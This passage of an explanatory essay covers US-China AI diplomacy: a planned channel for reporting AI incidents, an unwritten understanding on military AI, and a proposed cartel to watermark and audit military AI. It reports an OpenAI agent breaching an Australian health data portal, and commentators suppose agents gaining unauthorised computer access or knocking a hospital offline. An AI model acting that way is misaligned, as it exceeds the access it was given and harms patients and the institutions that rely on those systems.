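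The two leaders also emphasized different things. Trump wrote before the summit that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The White House gave no start date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the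 same article, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

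An incident channel wouldn't cover a powerful system that had not yet gone wrong. It could still reveal some unpublicized progress, because a government that explains how an AI agent broke into a hospital also shows what the agent can do. Some incidents would not stay between the two governments. When an OpenAI agent breached a health data portal in Australia, the Australian government announced it.

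On 10 November, Bessent described a somewhat broader dialogue. He said it was meant to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, and he expected the sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri, who has criticised the use of the race as an argument for deregulation, proposed going further. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), he suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

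Bessent announced an understanding on military AI after the Shenzhen summit of 19 November, but it appeared in no written statement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

UDN reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. There seems to be no public account of the meeting, so it is unclear whether it went ahead. Neither side has said that it has used the incident channel.

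### An AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose something much more formal. In their chapter of the RAND collection, they argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to see so much code and data that the inspection would reveal military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's forces.

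So they would leave AI itself alone and try to make its military uses easier to recognise. Their precedent is rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them but still launching satellites from pads above ground, so outsiders could tell missiles from space launchers.

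The leading states and companies would form a cartel to create such differences. Members might put a verifiable watermark in military AI, run it on separate hardware or isolated networks, and require it to show how it reached its decisions. They would audit one another and withhold military AI technology from states that refused the standards. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. Vaynman and Volpe think an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would not be enough because too many other governments and firms have the technology.

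They call this collusion, but it would work very differently from the silence over Korea. Washington and Moscow never wrote down what they were hiding or for how long, and each had to infer from the other's conduct what the other would accept. Cartel members would have explicit rules, a way to check on one another, and a way to punish cheats without exposing them publicly.

The weak point is that a cheat could leave the watermark out. To catch one, auditors would have to examine systems that their owners described as civilian, the kind of inspection Vaynman and Volpe say states will not accept. They answer that adopting standards early would make hidden programmes harder and more expensive to build later.

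They also assume that breakthroughs towards AGI will be fairly visible, because companies lead the field and profit from publicity. Kokotajlo predicts the opposite. If he is right, a cartel could correctly label every military system in service and still miss the most important advance because the company that made it had not announced it. Even if auditors found it, the public would hear about it only if the members chose to publish, and the company would have good commercial reasons to resist that.
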